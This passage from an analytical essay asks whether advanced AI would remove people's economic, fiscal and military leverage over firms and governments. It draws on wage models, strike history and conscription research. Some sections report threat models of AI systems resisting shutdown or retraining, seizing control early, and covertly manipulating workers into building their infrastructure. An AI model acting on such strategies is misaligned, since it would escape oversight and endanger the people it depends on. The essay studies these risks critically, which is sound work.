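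In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and robot factories make more robot factories. The third stage is nanotechnology, which means very small machines that can build almost anything. Small things reproduce faster, as bacteria do, and Forethought thinks the stock of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. It bases this estimate on biology (fruit fly populations can double in days, rats in about six weeks), so the estimate is evidence that such growth is physically possible but only weak evidence that engineers can achieve it.

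The second stage offers more to calculate with. Forethought estimates how long the first doubling of robots would take in two ways.

| | Starting from factories | Starting from one robot |
|---|---|---|
| What it costs | $5.4 trillion of physical capital in US manufacturing | $100,000 to make a humanoid |
| What it produces in a year | $2.6 trillion of value | $240,000 of work |
| Time to pay for a copy of itself | About 2 years | About 5 months |
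| After adjustments | About 1 year or less | About 1 year or less |

The factory method assumes that all the output could be new factories and machines. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives just over two years. Forethought then supposes that putting superhuman AI in charge would make the same equipment 2 to 4 times as productive, which cuts this to between six months and a year. It also ignores the cost of human labor, reasoning that automated plants could make up the difference by running day and night.

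The robot method starts with an American manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that never sleeps would do three times as much work, and matching the skill of the best workers would double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. At that rate it would pay for itself in five months. But the factories also have to be built, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then halves that estimate because AI would take over the design and office work that goes into making a robot.

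Both methods leave things out. If a tenth of the capital needed replacing each year, the two years in the first method would become about 2.6. Manufacturing also depends on mines and power stations, which tend to need more capital for each dollar of output than factories do. Most importantly, the robot method assumes a humanoid that can do any physical task as well as a person at today's prices, and Lee says nobody knows how to make one. Forethought gives "on the order of a year" in its main text and "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The longer figure looks safer, because the last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

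Lee might not object much to a doubling time of a year or two. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million robots. Starting from 100,000 robots, that takes ten doublings, or one every year or two. He and Cotra therefore disagree mostly about when a good enough robot will exist and how many are needed. Lee's median of fifty years implies that the prototype is 30 or 40 years away. Cotra talks of millions of robots, which would take five or six doublings from the same start.

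### Needed for their hands only

The first stage matters most for bargaining power, because AI would still need many people for physical work but hardly any for their knowledge. Forethought describes manual workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI can watch them work and tell them how to do it better. Cotra and Lee discuss a similar arrangement with earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubts people would put up with it and hopes they wouldn't.

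Electricians can bargain because their trade takes years to learn. If an AI system can talk any healthy adult through rewiring a cabinet, electricians will be competing with them all. Many of those adults would be looking for work, since one of Forethought's three factors is a wave of office workers moving into manual jobs. That wave would double physical output, but it would also make each worker easier to replace.

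The camera also makes coercion easier, because the workers already wear the surveillance equipment as part of the job. Whoever controls the AI could see who was slow and hear who was talking about a strike. Coercion isn't inevitable, and workers with good courts and savings could do well out of a tenfold rise in output. But to succeed, a strike would have to involve a very large share of the population, because almost anyone could replace the strikers.

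AI systems may not need human hands for long. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she expects AI to beat the best human experts at everything they can do remotely by the early 2030s. Such systems could then use human labor to build robots, and within a year or two machines might do all the work of making more machines. She expects AI systems to have this aim whether or not people still control them, because it would be useful either way.

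### Would the need restrain an AI system?

An AI system with goals its makers didn't intend, and enough ability to pursue them, would have a strong reason not to kill the people who keep its power on. Cotra writes that systems that wiped out humanity before they could look after themselves "would be taking themselves down with us". Dependence protects human lives in this way even if the AI is neither kind nor law-abiding.

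The need for human labor restrains an AI only if the AI cares about the long run. A system that could finish what it wanted in a week would lose little if the grid failed in a month. The system must also judge correctly how much it still needs people. Cotra expects a confusing period when robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the production chain, and nobody is sure how irreplaceable those people are. A system could overestimate itself, perhaps because it had every manual for a chip plant but didn't know what the manuals left out. If it then acted against people, they would be harmed even though it still needed them.

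A larger problem is that rulers can need people's labor without answering to them, as feudal lords did. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical jobs. Dependence might even be a reason to take control early. People who can repair a data center can also switch it off, so they are a threat to any AI system that needs them. Taking control would reduce that threat without interrupting the repairs.

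The protection people get from AI's dependence on their labor also weakens without the AI doing anything. Coal strikes gave governments a reason to switch to oil, and an AI system that depended on people would have the same sort of reason to develop robots. But it might be able to wait, because companies are already trying to build them for profit.

### How many people, and how easily replaced

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody has counted them, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. It would be hard to decide where to stop counting, because the people who keep AI running depend in turn on farmers, doctors and teachers. Still, even 80 million people would be only about 1 percent of humanity, so a reason to keep them alive and working is a weak guarantee for everyone else.

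The number of workers an AI system needs matters because controlling 20 million unwilling people would be a task on the scale of governing a country. Some would talk, some would refuse, and the system would need something like a police force to deal with them. Cotra worries that if a few thousand were enough, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could supply everything a hostile system needed, even if everyone else objected. Lee doesn't think the number could fall that low while there were still jobs robots couldn't do, because those jobs would be scattered across mines, forests and crawl spaces all over the world. If he is right, the need for human labor would remain a strong restraint for a long time, then weaken quickly once robots could do the last jobs.

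Workers' bargaining power can depend more on how hard they are to replace than on how many of them there are. If only ten thousand engineers were able to keep the chip plants running, they could halt production by staying at home. Ten million porters would have far less power if a billion other people could do their work. But the engineers might be tempted to accept very good terms for themselves instead of demanding safeguards for everyone.

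Workers also need to know whom they are dealing with. Cotra points out that AI systems might manipulate people, perhaps secretly, into building what the systems need. A technician who believes that a data center belongs to an ordinary insurance company will ask for the going rate. To ask for more, the technician would have to know how badly someone else needed the job done. Bargaining together would be harder still, because people working for a dozen apparently unrelated contractors have no reason to think of themselves as one workforce. In such a case, AI could depend entirely on human labor while the laborers had no bargaining power.

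Making AI systems identify themselves might help. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. Each official action would carry a digital certificate tracing it to the company. They want courts to be able to work out which AI did what, but workers could use the same records to find out who employed them. A system set on deceiving people would presumably avoid registering, or hire through a human front.

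### Trade and legal rights

Some scholars hope that mutual need can prevent a disaster rather than just postpone it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, because trade would then give both sides a lasting reason to keep the peace.

They begin with the present, in which an AI system is a company's property. A company that finds its system has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and a system that cares about those goals will want to prevent this. In their model, a side that attacks while the other does nothing gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. Both would prefer peace to a fight, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it creates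 a commitment problem, in which neither side can rely on the other's promise of peace because each would gain by breaking it.

No contract could solve this directly, since the victim of a successful attack couldn't sue, but small contracts might solve it indirectly. For example, people could give an AI system computing time in return for a cancer cure. In the model, each side earns 3 from each such trade, and they can then trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

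Salib and Goldstein don't discount future gains, and say that doing so would generally just mean more trades were necessary. That is too optimistic. If every trade has a one in a thousand chance of being the last, each side can expect about a thousand trades worth 3,000 in total, and attacking is the better choice from the start. With these payoffs, trade is better only if the chance of each trade being the last is below about 6 in 10,000. The exact figures are invented, but peace does depend on an AI system expecting trade to continue for a long time, and people who want peace have to hope that AI self-sufficiency won't end that trade.

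Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them, because of comparative advantage. They describe a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in thirty minutes. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI might pay people to look after its servers if its own computing time was too valuable to spend on steering robots.

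Trade protects people only if they don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein hope that powerful AI would end that shortage, for instance by inventing fusion reactors. Forethought, however, expects energy to be what finally limits the number of robots on Earth. If so, trade would protect people during the years of growth but stop protecting them near the end of that growth, when energy ran short.

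A person can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. Betty can't charge more than $500, however high her rent is. Similarly, an AI wouldn't pay a person more than it would cost to have a robot do the work, and that limit falls as robots get cheaper. Alice can only choose whether to trade with Betty, whereas a sufficiently powerful AI could also consider taking Betty's house.

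Salib and Goldstein have good evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could easily have destroyed the other and taken over its work. Planters in the Caribbean could have hired Africans for wages, and both sides might have gained, but the planters took the labor by force because they were able to.

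Salib and Goldstein accept that their case fails against an AI that could win easily and had nothing to gain from trade. They think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, because war is so wasteful. If a war would destroy a fifth of the world's resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect only 40 percent by fighting, so any peaceful split that gave both more than that would be better. As AI gets stronger, people might still avoid war but have to accept worse and worse terms. An AI with a 90 percent chance of winning could expect 72 percent from the same war, so people could keep at most 28 percent in any settlement it had reason to accept.

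The rights could speed this up, since a system that can own property can build wealth and use it to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withdraw a system's rights if it used its resources to become more dangerous to people, and they advise against giving AI systems rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to copy themselves freely. Arbel and colleagues add that almost any goal takes computing power and money, so the threat of losing them in court should make AI systems obey the law. That threat works while judges can send someone to disconnect the machines, but it would be much weaker once robots guarded the data centers and could repair them without human help.

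## What firms and treasuries still need from workers

Even if AI systems need people to mend their power lines for decades, firms and governments could stop needing almost everyone else. Premise 4 is that AI can bring this about. The first places to look for signs of it are payrolls and tax receipts. So far, most employers seem to need their staff about as much as before.

### Jobs in late 2026

US unemployment was 4 percent in November, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), which attributes the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce that month (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), so it is less encouraging than it looks. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year and prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's work bought slightly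 less than a year earlier.

AI's part in this is hard to measure. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count misses jobs that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but preferred to blame on AI.

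The same economists estimate that construction employment tied to data centers has run 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. The two figures measure different things, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other. The construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, but for now AI's most visible effect on hiring is greater demand for construction workers and electricians.

By another firm's count, announced layoffs blamed on AI peaked at 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. The drop is weak evidence that the danger has passed. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, employers could learn to manage without many of their staff years before the layoff figures show it.

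The AI companies are further along. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to a report on its stock market filing (Montoro 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). In August Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. None of that work was fully autonomous. An engineer who no longer types code but decides what to build and checks the result may be harder to do without than before, because more work now depends on each decision. That would change once Claude could make those decisions too.

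### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models what happens to wages if AI can eventually do every job. He assumes that people discover how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, including physical work done through machines, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work, some amount of computing power is then enough to replace one person. Replacing a good therapist might take a vast amount, but Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a human if the alternative were a tireless team of the world's best.

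Restrepo divides all work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if indefinite economic growth requires either the amount of that work or its value to grow without limit too. Producing energy, moving goods and doing science are likely examples. Work is accessory if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and without a huge rise in its price. He suggests arts and crafts, fine dining, perhaps the courts, and the work of academic economists as examples.

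In the model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people produced energy, for example, the limited number of people would limit the energy supply, which would hold back everything else. The price of energy would then rise until it was profitable to use computers to produce it. Some accessory work may stay entirely human, but only because there are already plenty of people to do it and the computers are worth more elsewhere.

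After that, people and computers simply add to each other. With one type of worker, and all work automated, the result is

output = A × (Q + H × c)

where Q is the total amount of computing power, H is the number of workers, c is the computing power it would take to replace one of them, and A is what a unit of computing power produces. A worker's wage is A × c, the value of the computing power that the worker saves. Workers' share of all income, the labor share, is H × c divided by (Q + H × c). More computing power leaves the wage where it was and pushes the labor share toward zero.

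### Higher pay and less leverage

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. If AI then arrives, and a unit of computing power produces 1 while replacing a worker takes 0.9 units, each worker's pay rises 50%, from 0.6 to 0.9.

| | Before AI | 910 units of computing power | 8,910 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
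| Pay per worker | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labor share | 60% | 9% | 1% |
| Output if everyone stops work | 0 | 910 | 8,910 |
| What owners lose if everyone stops work | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most for bargaining power. Before AI, a general strike stops production, so the owners save 60 in wages but lose their own income of 40. With 910 units of computing power, a general strike cuts output by 90 but also saves the owners 90 in wages, so they are no worse off. Workers earn much more than before, but a general strike now hurts only them. Restrepo writes that if half the population stopped working, "no one would notice".

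The example exaggerates a little. A sudden strike would cause some trouble while operators moved computers onto the strikers' work. People in accessory jobs that nobody has automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, so by acting together they could push their pay up to that cost, but no higher.

Workers might have more leverage during the transition. If computing power is the bottleneck, Restrepo expects automation to be gradual and total wages never to fall. If computing power is already sufficient and software is the bottleneck, automation is more erratic, and people whose jobs are automated last can earn far more than they will in the end. Knowing that this premium was temporary would give them a reason to bargain hard and early.

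Restrepo's figures suggest that a full collapse of the labor share could take a while. He uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. On those numbers, all the computers on Earth matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and matching 8 billion people would take 16 to 23 doublings of computing capacity. But the brain's capacity is a poor guide to how much computing it takes to replace a worker. A pocket calculator can replace a person who does sums with a tiny fraction of that capacity, and Claude evidently outpaces programmers without needing a data center for each one.

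A milder version could arrive by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios without saying how likely each is. In the extreme one, AI affects about half of today's office and professional work by 2030, and output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Since 45 percent of 1.32 is about 60 percent of 1, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital get the whole gain.

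Within that total, wages in office and professional jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and wages in all other jobs nearly 34 percent higher. Electricians and construction workers would have more bargaining power than they do today, and accountants would lose theirs. But the paper leaves out advances in robotics, so the electricians' gains partly reflect that assumption. The gains also depend on how fast investors can supply new capital. If they are slow, average wages in the extreme scenario end up 9 percent below the no-AI path instead of 10 percent above it.

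### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Many economists respond to forecasts like these by citing comparative advantage, the principle that explains why a lawyer might hire an accountant even if the lawyer is faster at tax returns. The principle alone implies that people will have work, but not that the work will pay a living wage.

Restrepo's model offers a much better argument than the usual one because it sets a floor on total wages. If competitive markets put everyone to their best use, total wages can't fall below what they were before AI, although some workers can lose badly while others gain. If AI made workers as a group poorer, some of them could move to a zone without AI, taking their share of tools, and earn their old wages by producing and trading among themselves as people do now. But no such move can raise total output when markets already use everyone in the best way,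 so people must already be earning at least as much outside the zone.

Restrepo also identifies the zone's need for land and energy as the weak point of the argument, which fails if the AI economy uses up something that people also need.

An essay from the research group Epoch AI starts from there. It treats AI that can do any job as an enormous increase in the number of workers. More workers with the same tools and land produce less each, so wages fall unless tools and technology keep up. The essay uses a standard formula for output:

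Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

L is labor (people and AI together), K is capital such as machines and railroads, W is land and A is technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output.

In an invented example, a is 0.6, b is 0.3, c is 0.1, and AI multiplies the supply of labor by 1,000. If capital stays the same, wages fall by 94 percent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, and doubling A would restore them. This is why Epoch AI thinks technology could keep wages up for many years.

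In the same example, however, with capital growing too, the rent on an acre rises about 500-fold while wages halve, so a day's pay rents about a thousandth of the land it used to. Better technology doesn't change that fraction, because in this formula it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. People who must buy their food would need farming to use far less land.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers who couldn't eat died and the survivors could ask for more. AI removes that limit, because operators would keep adding AI workers as long as each one earned more than the cost of its electricity, which might be less than the cost of a person's food. Epoch AI guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

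The two arguments rest on different assumptions about scarcity. The wage floor depends on people always being able to get the land, energy and tools to carry on as before. Epoch AI assumes that AI keeps multiplying until land or energy runs short, and that technology can't improve forever. Those assumptions will surely hold eventually. In the essay's example, growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But we can infer little about the next 20 years from a limit that far off. The one in three figure therefore depends on AI multiplying faster than factories and railroads over that period, and AI could help build those too.

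Ownership may matter more than either assumption. A family that owns its farm can ignore high land prices or sell at a large profit, and Epoch AI says people could live well on dividends or government payments after wages collapse. But workers lose bargaining power even in the optimistic case. In Restrepo's model, wages hold up, but the owners would lose nothing in a general strike.

### Workers as customers

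Firms also need people to buy things. Mass production depends on mass consumption, so employers have an interest in good wages. The usual example is Henry Ford's decision in 1914 to pay five dollars a day.

A single employer has little interest in paying workers so that they can buy its goods. A supermarket that replaces a cashier might save $35,000 a year in wages and put at most $3,000 of grocery sales to that cashier at risk. If every employer does the same, they may all lose customers, but none of them can prevent it by keeping its own workers. Reducing turnover gave Henry Ford a better reason to pay well than selling cars to his workers did. In 1913, so many workers quit that his company had to hire about 52,000 people to keep about 14,000 jobs filled.

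Employers as a group might still suffer a slump. Restrepo's model can't produce one because it assumes that someone buys everything the economy makes. Korinek and colleagues say their model also leaves out the spiral in which job losses reduce spending, which leads to more job losses. A bad enough slump could slow automation by making new data centers unprofitable, but it could also speed automation up if Briggs is right that firms automate in recessions.

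In the longer run, demand doesn't have to come from wages. In *The AI curse*, an August 2026 essay, the law professor Stephen Holmes lists exports, government purchases, credit and payments to households as alternatives. Owners can also buy from one another, as Carvalho's factory family does in the extreme case. Companies are already spending over $1 trillion worldwide on AI this year, according to Lichtenberg, and that spending keeps builders and chipmakers busy whether or not households buy more.

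AI companies' customers are largely employers. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic put its potential market at $40 trillion a year, based largely on what the world's knowledge workers earn. That money would come out of employers' wage bills, so AI companies need wages mainly as spending that their products can replace.

Even where firms need customers, that need gives little power to people who live on a government stipend. They can boycott one brand of soap and buy another, but they can't threaten the source of their money, because they do nothing to produce it. Holmes worries that such a society would keep up consumption while "hollowing out citizenship".

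### Workers as taxpayers

Treasuries depend heavily on taxing pay. The US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year. Around 35 percent came from payroll taxes, about half from the individual income tax, and only 11 percent from the corporate income tax. The individual income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and business profits, but if about two-thirds of it falls on pay, taxes on labor supply roughly two-thirds of federal revenue. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, income tax and social insurance contributions make up about half of all tax revenue, and much of the rest is sales tax on things people buy with their wages.

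Treasuries could go on depending on workers for a while after employers stop. In the extreme scenario for 2030, income from work is about the same as it would have been without AI, and income from capital is 81 percent higher. If tax rates stayed the same and all revenue from sources other than pay rose in step with capital income, total revenue would rise by about a quarter, and taxes on labor would still supply a little over half of it. The government would therefore have a strong reason to keep people in work, especially with unemployment near 12 percent and benefits to pay.

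A treasury that collects less tax on wages can easily tax profits instead. Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI recommend this, and it may be the best available policy for people who have lost their jobs. But it would make the treasury depend on a few large companies instead of millions of wage earners, which could give those companies bargaining power over the government. The oil states offer some evidence on whether governments that stop taxing their people also stop listening to them.

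### Strikes and staff revolts

Some workers are already using their leverage to limit how AI is used, with mixed results. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. But the contract binds only the studios that signed it, so it wouldn't stop an AI company from making films on its own.

Dockworkers had a stronger position. In October 2024 they closed ports from Maine to Texas, and within three days employers had offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years. The final contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Ships can't easily unload anywhere else, and an idle port costs other industries a lot of money, so dockworkers have bargaining power close to that of Mitchell's coal miners. During the six-year contract, employers can study automated ports in other countries.

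In chip plants, the results of strikes and strike threats have depended on how badly the company needed uninterrupted production. Samsung's largest union called its first strike in July 2024. Only a minority of workers joined, the company reported no loss of production, and the strikers went back within a month without a wage deal. In 2025 unions at SK Hynix, which makes the memory chips that AI processors rely on, threatened to strike while demand was booming. The company agreed to put 10 percent of its operating profit into bonuses. These workers got a share of the AI boom for themselves but asked for nothing on behalf of anyone else.

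The most effective threat so far came from employees without a union. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees said they would leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had leverage because they had good jobs to go to, acted together, and couldn't have been replaced in time. They used it to bring Altman back and to save a share sale that was about to make many of them rich.

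Staff have also used this pressure for public ends. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with Israel. The later protest was much smaller, and Google had been cutting staff for more than a year, so the company probably had less to fear from resignations.

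Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* (July 2026) that AI will make organizing harder still, because it eliminates jobs before the people in them come to think of themselves as workers with a common cause. He describes an experienced software engineer who now mostly manages coding agents and seems proud of it. The OpenAI revolt, in which staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, suggests that people like this can organize in a weekend when they care enough. But they may not have this leverage for long. KSL reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August. Agents don't threaten to quit, so a walkout would interrupt less of the research as they lead more of it.

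Anthropic's employees have one power that would survive even if Claude did all the work, because it comes from the company's rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting employees, but only together with the founders, overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission.

### Permission to build

Data centers also need land, water, electricity and local consent, which Holmes argues give ordinary citizens "one of the last forms of leverage" in an economy they don't own. He cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area, and 48 percent strongly opposed one. Opponents commonly complain about power bills, water and a huge building that brings few permanent jobs.

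This leverage has an advantage over the power to strike because it doesn't depend on anyone's labor. A company with perfect robots would still need a site and a grid connection. A county can also act through officials already in office, whereas strikers have to organize first and then go without pay.

A county's bargaining power depends on the developer's next-best site. If one county in Virginia refuses, the developer can try the next, or another state, or the Gulf. Opposition by 71 percent of the public makes willing counties harder to find, but a developer needs only a few. A poor county may accept terms that a rich one would reject.

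Holmes warns that local permission is leverage "only so long as it must be asked for", and that a determined government can stop asking. It can use eminent domain to force owners to sell their land. Congress could strip counties of their say over where data centers go, and a president could use emergency powers over the electricity grid. Holmes is discouraged by what has happened in American history to communities that hold land the powerful want but supply nothing else they need.

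He may be too gloomy about the near future. A government that overrode hundreds of counties would have to face their voters, and 71 percent is a large share of voters. But this protection depends on elections, so it can't be what keeps elections safe.

A county that approves a data center gives up its veto but gains another kind of leverage, because a finished data center can't move. The county can tax it, charge it more for water or refuse to let it expand, unless the developer settled those terms before construction.

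## Soldiers and officials who can refuse orders

A government needs people's help to take land against a county's wishes. A lawyer files the papers, a judge signs the order, and police remove an owner who won't leave. Any of them could refuse, lose the file or call a newspaper. The government can pay their salaries with money from oil or AI, but they may still disobey.

Soldiers can settle a political crisis in an afternoon by refusing to fire, whereas strikers may have to go without pay for months before an employer gives in. Officials have some of the same power. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor while the elected government fled. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut the city down. Kapp gave up after four days.

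Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country needs many willing people, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be".

Many scholars think men won the vote because governments needed them to fight. Soldiers can also protect existing rights by refusing to fire on civilians.

### Votes for soldiers

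Governments haven't always needed millions of soldiers. Before railways, an army mostly lived off the land it marched through, and one that large would soon have starved. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) has figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In wars after 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, the share of the population under arms was about 2 percentage points higher than before. The eighteenth-century average was 1.6 percent.

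After 1970, as missiles let armies hit distant targets precisely, the share fell by about the same amount. This result is less certain, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the link with cruise missiles disappears if one leaves out both world wars. Still, one set of inventions seems to have created the need for mass armies and another seems to have removed much of it. Onorato and colleagues were explaining the size of armies and did not test whether the soldiers won the vote.

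Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that an elite that needs soldiers may have to offer them votes rather than just money. Conscripts fight hard only if winning is worth something to them, and they have reason to doubt a promise of money because the elite will be tempted to stop paying once peace looks secure.

As a simplified example, suppose the elite has promised to share income with the soldiers, which costs it 5 a year. If it breaks the promise, the soldiers won't try in the next war, and losing that war would cost the elite 100. Just after a war, the chance of another within the year may be 20 percent, so breaking the promise would save 5 but bring an expected loss of 20. After a long peace, the chance may be 2 percent, so the expected loss is only 2 and the elite does better by breaking the promise. If the soldiers have the vote, they can set the taxes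 themselves and don't need to rely on the promise.

In this model, an elite with little to lose from defeat concedes nothing. An elite that would lose almost everything can make a believable promise of money, so it doesn't need to share power. Ticchi and Vindigni say their theory can explain why Prussia, and later Germany, built a welfare state without becoming democratic. But they treat the vote as a permanent transfer of power, and according to the AI argument, that transfer might not last if the elite no longer needed soldiers.

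In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites also motivated soldiers by providing public goods, taking less for themselves and promoting a shared national identity.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) provides the best statistical evidence on the vote. It covers 1,371 cases, each one country in one year, in which some men still couldn't vote. Governments extended the vote to poorer men 47 times. The estimated chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 percent in countries without conscription, in both war and peace. In countries with conscription, it was 11.9 percent in wartime and 2.3 percent in peacetime, though the peacetime difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

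Conscription had no such link to votes for women, whom governments rarely drafted, so a general wartime enthusiasm for reform probably doesn't explain the result. It also had no link to wider democratic changes, such as parliaments taking control of governments. Elites who mainly feared that armed men would come home and start a revolution would have had reason to make broader concessions, especially after the fighting, so the pattern fits a bargain better. This gives some support to premise 3, the claim that people's leverage made governments answerable, but with only 47 extensions, a handful of cases could change the estimates.

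Canada offers an unusually clear example of exchanging votes for military service. In 1917 it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and men under 21, and took it away from conscientious objectors and many citizens born in enemy countries.

But a vote doesn't always bring control. All German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but the chancellor answered to the emperor.

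### After the draft

Britain stopped drafting men in 1960, the United States in 1973, France in 2001 and Germany in 2011. All four kept universal suffrage, though governments might have been expected to take back the vote if they had granted it because they needed soldiers. During the Vietnam War, Americans argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 the voting age fell from 21 to 18. It stayed at 18 after the draft ended.

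Ingesson and colleagues studied many more countries and found no link between conscription and either coups or the survival of democracy. Conscripts refused to join French officers who tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, but other conscripts helped carry out Chile's coup in 1973. Ingesson and colleagues suspect that the attitudes of professional officers matter more than how an army recruits its ordinary soldiers.

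The evidence on redistribution is less clear. Scheve and Stasavage have argued elsewhere that governments raised taxes on the rich in the twentieth century to compensate people who fought in the world wars. The top US income tax rate fell after the draft ended, from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. But Britain still taxed the highest earnings at 83 percent in the late 1970s, well over a decade after its last conscripts finished their service. Unions also weakened in the 1980s, and moving money abroad became easier, so the end of the draft is only one possible cause of the tax cuts.

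European governments also gave up conscription when democracy was doing well. According to *The Future of Conscription*, the military's role in European states had been shrinking for decades, and abolition after 1989 was the last step. Haltiner and Szvircsev Tresch point to the end of the Cold War, more operations abroad and a younger generation less willing to serve the state unconditionally (*European civil–military relations in transition*). As armies drafted fewer men, conscription also seemed more unfair to those they did draft.

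Some people may even have trusted the state more because it did not conscript them. *Military Culture and Institutional Trust* (Bove, Di Leo and Giani, 2022) compared men in 15 European countries who were among the last to serve with men who just escaped the draft. Those who served trusted institutions less, while ending conscription made no difference to trust among women of similar ages. The effect was stronger in post-socialist countries, according to LSE's *Why reintroducing military conscription in Europe would be counterproductive* (2022), but abolition there was often part of a wider defense reform. Trust is also a poor measure of accountability, since people who trust a government may watch it less closely.

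The bigger problem with using the end of conscription as a test is that governments still needed soldiers. The United States still has about 1.3 million people in its active forces, and volunteers can refuse orders just as conscripts can. These governments also still needed workers and taxpayers. People have kept the vote after one of the reasons for granting it disappeared, but no democracy has yet lost all of those reasons at once.

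### Leipzig, Cairo and Bahrain

On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Around 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for them, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some of the militiamen, who worked in local factories, had not reported for duty, and many of the riot police were young conscripts. The acting local party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions but got no clear answer. He pulled the forces back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

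Officials in Leipzig held back from using force without any unit having to mutiny, because they couldn't count on their men and didn't want to be responsible for a massacre. They couldn't count on outside help either, because the Soviet Union kept its troops in their barracks.

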